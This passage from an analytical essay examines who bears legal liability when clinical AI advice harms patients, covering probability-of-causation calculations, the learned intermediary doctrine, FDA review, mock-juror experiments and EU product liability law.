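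More manufacturers could also rely entirely on non-clinical evidence, and the Commission wants to encourage computer simulation. Simulation can work well when engineers understand the physics of a device, such as a hip implant under load. It is much weaker evidence for a treatment policy learned from hospital records. Gottesman and colleagues' simulated sepsis policy, for example, received an implausibly high score.

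Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by basing the evidence they require on the manufacturer's claim as well as the device's class. If software applies an established guideline, its manufacturer could rely on the trials behind that guideline. If software recommends a treatment or dose that no trial supports, lawmakers could require its manufacturer to compare patients treated with and without the advice, whether or not a doctor approves each recommendation.

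## Who is liable when advice is followed or refused

Suppose a system trained on the infection records without data on severity advises a doctor to withhold the drug from a severely ill woman. The doctor agrees, and she dies. Her family can sue the doctor, the hospital or the developer. In a negligence claim, they have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her death, and that the law compensates the resulting damage. In a product liability claim against the developer, they generally have to show that the software was defective rather than that the developer breached a duty.

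A missed finding on a scan, such as a bleed, is easier to litigate because another radiologist can look for it on the same scan. Hindsight may make the bleed seem more obvious than it was, and the claimant still has to show that spotting it would have changed the outcome.

The woman's chart cannot show whether she needed the drug. A good trial could show that the advice to withhold it was bad for patients like her, but not that the drug would have saved her.

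### One third of the deaths

In the infection example, 60 of every 100 severe patients die without the drug and 40 die with it. The 20 extra deaths are one third of the 60. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, and a one-in-three chance does not meet that standard. All 60 families could lose their cases, although the advice caused at least 20 of the deaths.

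One third is only the lowest possible figure. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, work out how much group data can reveal about an individual case. Here, the probability of causation (PC) is the chance that a patient who died without the drug would have survived with it. RR is the risk of death without the drug divided by the risk with it, or 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the figures are free of confounding and apply to this patient, then

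1 − 1/RR ≤ PC ≤ the smaller of 1 and P(survive with drug) / P(die without drug)

The data allow any figure from a lower limit of 1 − 1/1.5, or one third, to an upper limit of 0.6/0.6, or 1.

The range is wide because a trial does not show which patients the drug saves and which it kills. If the drug kills no one, the 40 patients who would die with it would also die without it, and PC is exactly one third. But suppose the drug would save 35 of the 100 patients and kill 15 others who would have lived without it. The trial would show the same death rates, but withholding the drug would have caused 35 of the 60 deaths, or 58 percent. Evidence that the drug kills some patients could therefore help the family's case.

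If the risk ratio is above 2, the lower limit is above one half, and some courts use this threshold as a test. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists American decisions that apply it. In one, a 2001 breast implant case, the court excluded an expert's opinion on causation and noted that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a relative risk above 2. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) calls the test a conservative interpretation of "more probable than not". A ratio above 2 is enough to show probable causation if there is no confounding, but a ratio below 2 does not disprove it. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, makes the same point and adds that courts must weigh the ratio alongside other evidence about the claimant.

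Records of what people do outside a trial can sometimes narrow the range for the probability that an action caused an outcome. In an example that Dawid and colleagues use, 12 percent of people in a trial recover from a headache without aspirin and 30 percent recover with it. For someone who took aspirin and recovered, the probability that the aspirin was responsible is between 60 and 100 percent. If, outside the trial, 12 percent of all similar people both skip the aspirin and recover, they account for everyone who would recover without it, so the aspirin was responsible for every recovery among those who took it. Real data will rarely give such an exact answer, but a hospital's records of which advice its doctors follow may be useful evidence in a later lawsuit.

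Courts in medical cases often ask instead whether the patient would probably have survived with proper care. The woman had a 60 percent chance of surviving with the drug, so her family might win in full even though the same figures fail the doubled-risk test. But 60 percent may overstate her chance, because patients who die without the drug may be sicker than the average severe patient, and so less likely to have survived with it.

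A patient whose chance of recovery was below one half even with proper care can be denied any damages. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delayed cancer diagnosis had cut a man's chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 percent. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured anyway. Courts in many American states would treat the lost chance as an injury in itself. A common formula multiplies full damages by the lost percentage points, which would have given him 17 percent of full damages.

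All these calculations depend on using the correct risks. If the hospital's records also did not record severity, the developer's expert could truthfully testify that treated patients died more often.

### The doctor and the learned intermediary

A doctor who follows bad advice can still be negligent. Courts have traditionally asked whether the doctor used the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have, and some now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done. If guidelines clearly call for the drug, the doctor who withheld it from the woman will need a better reason than the software's recommendation. Experts could defend either decision if guidelines leave the choice open, as they do on when to add vasopressin in septic shock.

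Refusing advice may also become legally risky. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using AI once an accurate tool becomes standard in their field. The argument is more convincing for tools with measured accuracy than for treatment advice that no trial has tested.

The family may prefer to sue the developer, since the doctor could not have known that severity was missing from the training data. In the United States, one obstacle is the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer meets its duty to warn about a prescription product by adequately warning the doctor, not the patient. According to Reed Smith's *One headcount to learned intermediary rule them all*, the doctrine has support in all 50 states and covers medical devices as well as drugs.

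To win, the family has to show both that the warning was inadequate and that a better one would have changed what happened. Hollingsworth LLP's *Non-Prescribing Treating Physicians and Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2026) discusses a case against the drug company Eli Lilly, in which a federal appeals court ruled against a stroke patient because he had not established this causal link. In the infection case, the family would need evidence that the doctor would have rejected the advice if the developer had disclosed the missing variable.

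The doctrine assumes that a doctor can use the manufacturer's warnings to judge the risk to a particular patient. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that this assumption fits generative AI poorly, because a doctor at work may be less able than the developer to detect evidence that is fluently written but fabricated. The same objection applies to a dosing policy learned from confounded records, but much less to software that applies a published guideline.

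The doctrine also covers only failures to warn. The family could instead claim that training a treatment adviser without data on severity was a design defect, or that the hospital was negligent in buying or supervising the system. *Beyond Automation* stresses that product defect, organizational failure and professional fault may have different legal bases, so courts must assess them separately.

### Software that FDA never reviewed

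A developer whose software qualifies for the FDA exemption can sell it without FDA review but can still be sued. FDA review can protect a manufacturer from some lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims over devices that have gone through premarket approval, the strictest form of review. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) process. Most AI devices that FDA has authorized came through that process, so an exempt developer generally gives up little legal protection.

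The developer of exempt software loses the chance to tell a jury that FDA examined the product. It also does not have to send FDA the reports of deaths and serious injuries that device manufacturers must file, so the family loses a possible source of evidence about similar cases.

The exemption could also affect who is held liable. It requires that the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so the developer could argue that the doctor was responsible for catching the mistake. But if the developer never disclosed that severity was missing, the family could reply that the doctor had no real chance to review the advice, and that the software may not have qualified for the exemption.

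### When the patient gets the advice directly

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets a manufacturer warn the doctor instead of the patient, does not protect a developer whose chatbot tells patients directly what to take. In a test they describe, ChatGPT reported no interaction between Paxlovid, a Covid-19 treatment, and verapamil, a blood pressure drug, although taking them together can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5 percent had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medications because of its answers.

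Courts have not yet decided which legal theory will apply. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal district court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product in a claim of defective design. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review that ruling. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* discusses a newer suit, *Winters v. OpenAI*, which alleges that a chatbot's safety disclaimers "faded" as the conversation went on.

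Etkin and Joralemon also suggest that doctors may become liable for failing to ask whether a patient has taken advice from a chatbot, though they cite no case in which a court has found a doctor negligent for this. Doctors already have to ask what patients are taking, but the answer may not reveal that a patient has stopped a prescribed drug on a chatbot's advice. Asking about chatbots takes a few seconds, so it is sensible whether or not courts ever require it.

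### What mock jurors make of it

Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have tested how people judge hypothetical ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analyzed 1,356 responses, with most of the others excluded for failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

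Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table groups some of the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

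| Participants and dose given | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020: standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| American adults, 2020: nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023: standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| American adults, 2023: nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians, 2023–24: standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians, 2023–24: nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |

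In 2020, giving the dose the AI recommended raised the rating by 1.22 points, whether or not that dose was standard, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. A doctor who received nonstandard advice therefore gained nothing by refusing it. Tacconelli and colleagues found the same overall pattern among Americans three years later, but following the AI's advice then raised the rating by only 0.42 points. Accepting and refusing nonstandard advice led to about the same ratings in all three of their groups.

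Studies of image reading suggest a harsher penalty for disagreeing with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 people. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the scenario did not mention AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

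In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026) tested whether it matters if a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had also read it beforehand, 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) did. Doctors who write down a treatment plan before seeing an AI's advice might get similar protection, but this study did not test that.

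Other lessons from radiology are harder to apply to advice. In the 2025 experiment, when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but a third did if they were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Developers of dosing advice have no comparable error rate to show a jury.

The dosing experiments also left out causation, the hardest part of a real case. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that it was not in dispute, which left them to judge only whether the doctor had acted reasonably. In court, the patient's lawyer would first have to show that the other dose would have led to a better outcome.

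None of these experiments can predict how often doctors will lose in court. Participants read short descriptions but did not hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors, and the dosing studies measured ratings instead of verdicts. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court, though what jurors would probably decide still matters in a settlement.

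The direction of the results is still a concern because device rules often rely on doctors to reject bad advice, and these experiments suggest that a doctor who wrongly rejects advice may look worse than one who accepts it. Grayson Baird, one of the *Nature Health* researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary follow-up tests as a result. The same incentive could lead doctors to approve recommended doses they doubt.

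### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 gives patients more help against developers. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. As under the 1985 directive it replaces, the claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defective product caused the damage.

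The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers can also be liable for a defect that appeared only after sale, if it came from an update under their control. The developer of the sepsis alerts could therefore be liable if retraining switched them off.

Pure information does not count as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer might argue that a recommended dose is also just information, but that seems weak for software whose main function is to calculate doses. Courts have yet to rule on this argument under the new directive.

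A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. For the woman's family, the most useful documents might be the list of variables in the training data and any tests of the advice on severe cases.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Bad treatment advice is rarely an obvious malfunction, so claimants harmed by it will probably rely more on the other two grounds. If they establish a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

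A broader presumption applies in complex cases. If the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, but proving it remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court must presume it. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity.

Manufacturers can rebut all of these presumptions. Suppose the family shows that the software was defective because it ignored severity. A death from an untreated infection is typical of that defect, so the court would presume that the defect caused the death. The developer could answer that 40 of every 60 such patients would have died even with the drug. But that figure assumes the drug never kills a patient who would have survived without it, and the developer would now have to defend that assumption. The presumption therefore matters most when the evidence leaves a wide range of possible answers about causation.

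The directive does not cover a doctor's or hospital's negligence, which remains a matter for national law.

### The argument over a second directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

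Members of the European Parliament clashed over that decision on October 22, 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right wanted less regulation. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission said it had supported the directive, but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. The Commission also pointed to the AI Act and the new product liability rules. The split was not entirely along party lines, since the German conservative Axel Voss included liability requirements in his proposal for international AI inspections.

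Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Tech Policy Press that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims. He is right, but reviving the old proposal would do little for the woman's family. Claimants would still have to prove that the AI's output caused the damage. According to its preamble, the proposal also didn't need to cover cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person then decided what to do, because the harm could be traced to that person's decision.

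Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told Parliament, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The cause of harm can be harder to identify with bad advice than with an exploding charger, because a patient who dies after bad advice may appear to have died of the disease.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* favours compensating patients without establishing who was to blame, because doctors are unlikely to catch most of an AI system's errors and patients will therefore struggle to prove negligence. That would spare the family a dispute over whether the doctor should have overruled the software. Most such schemes still pay only if the care caused the injury, so the family's claim could again fail on causation. A scheme could instead pay a share of the damages to every family in the same position. If the drug never kills anyone, paying each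 of the 60 families one third of full damages would total the same as fully compensating the 20 families whose relatives died because of the advice, and nobody would have to identify those 20.
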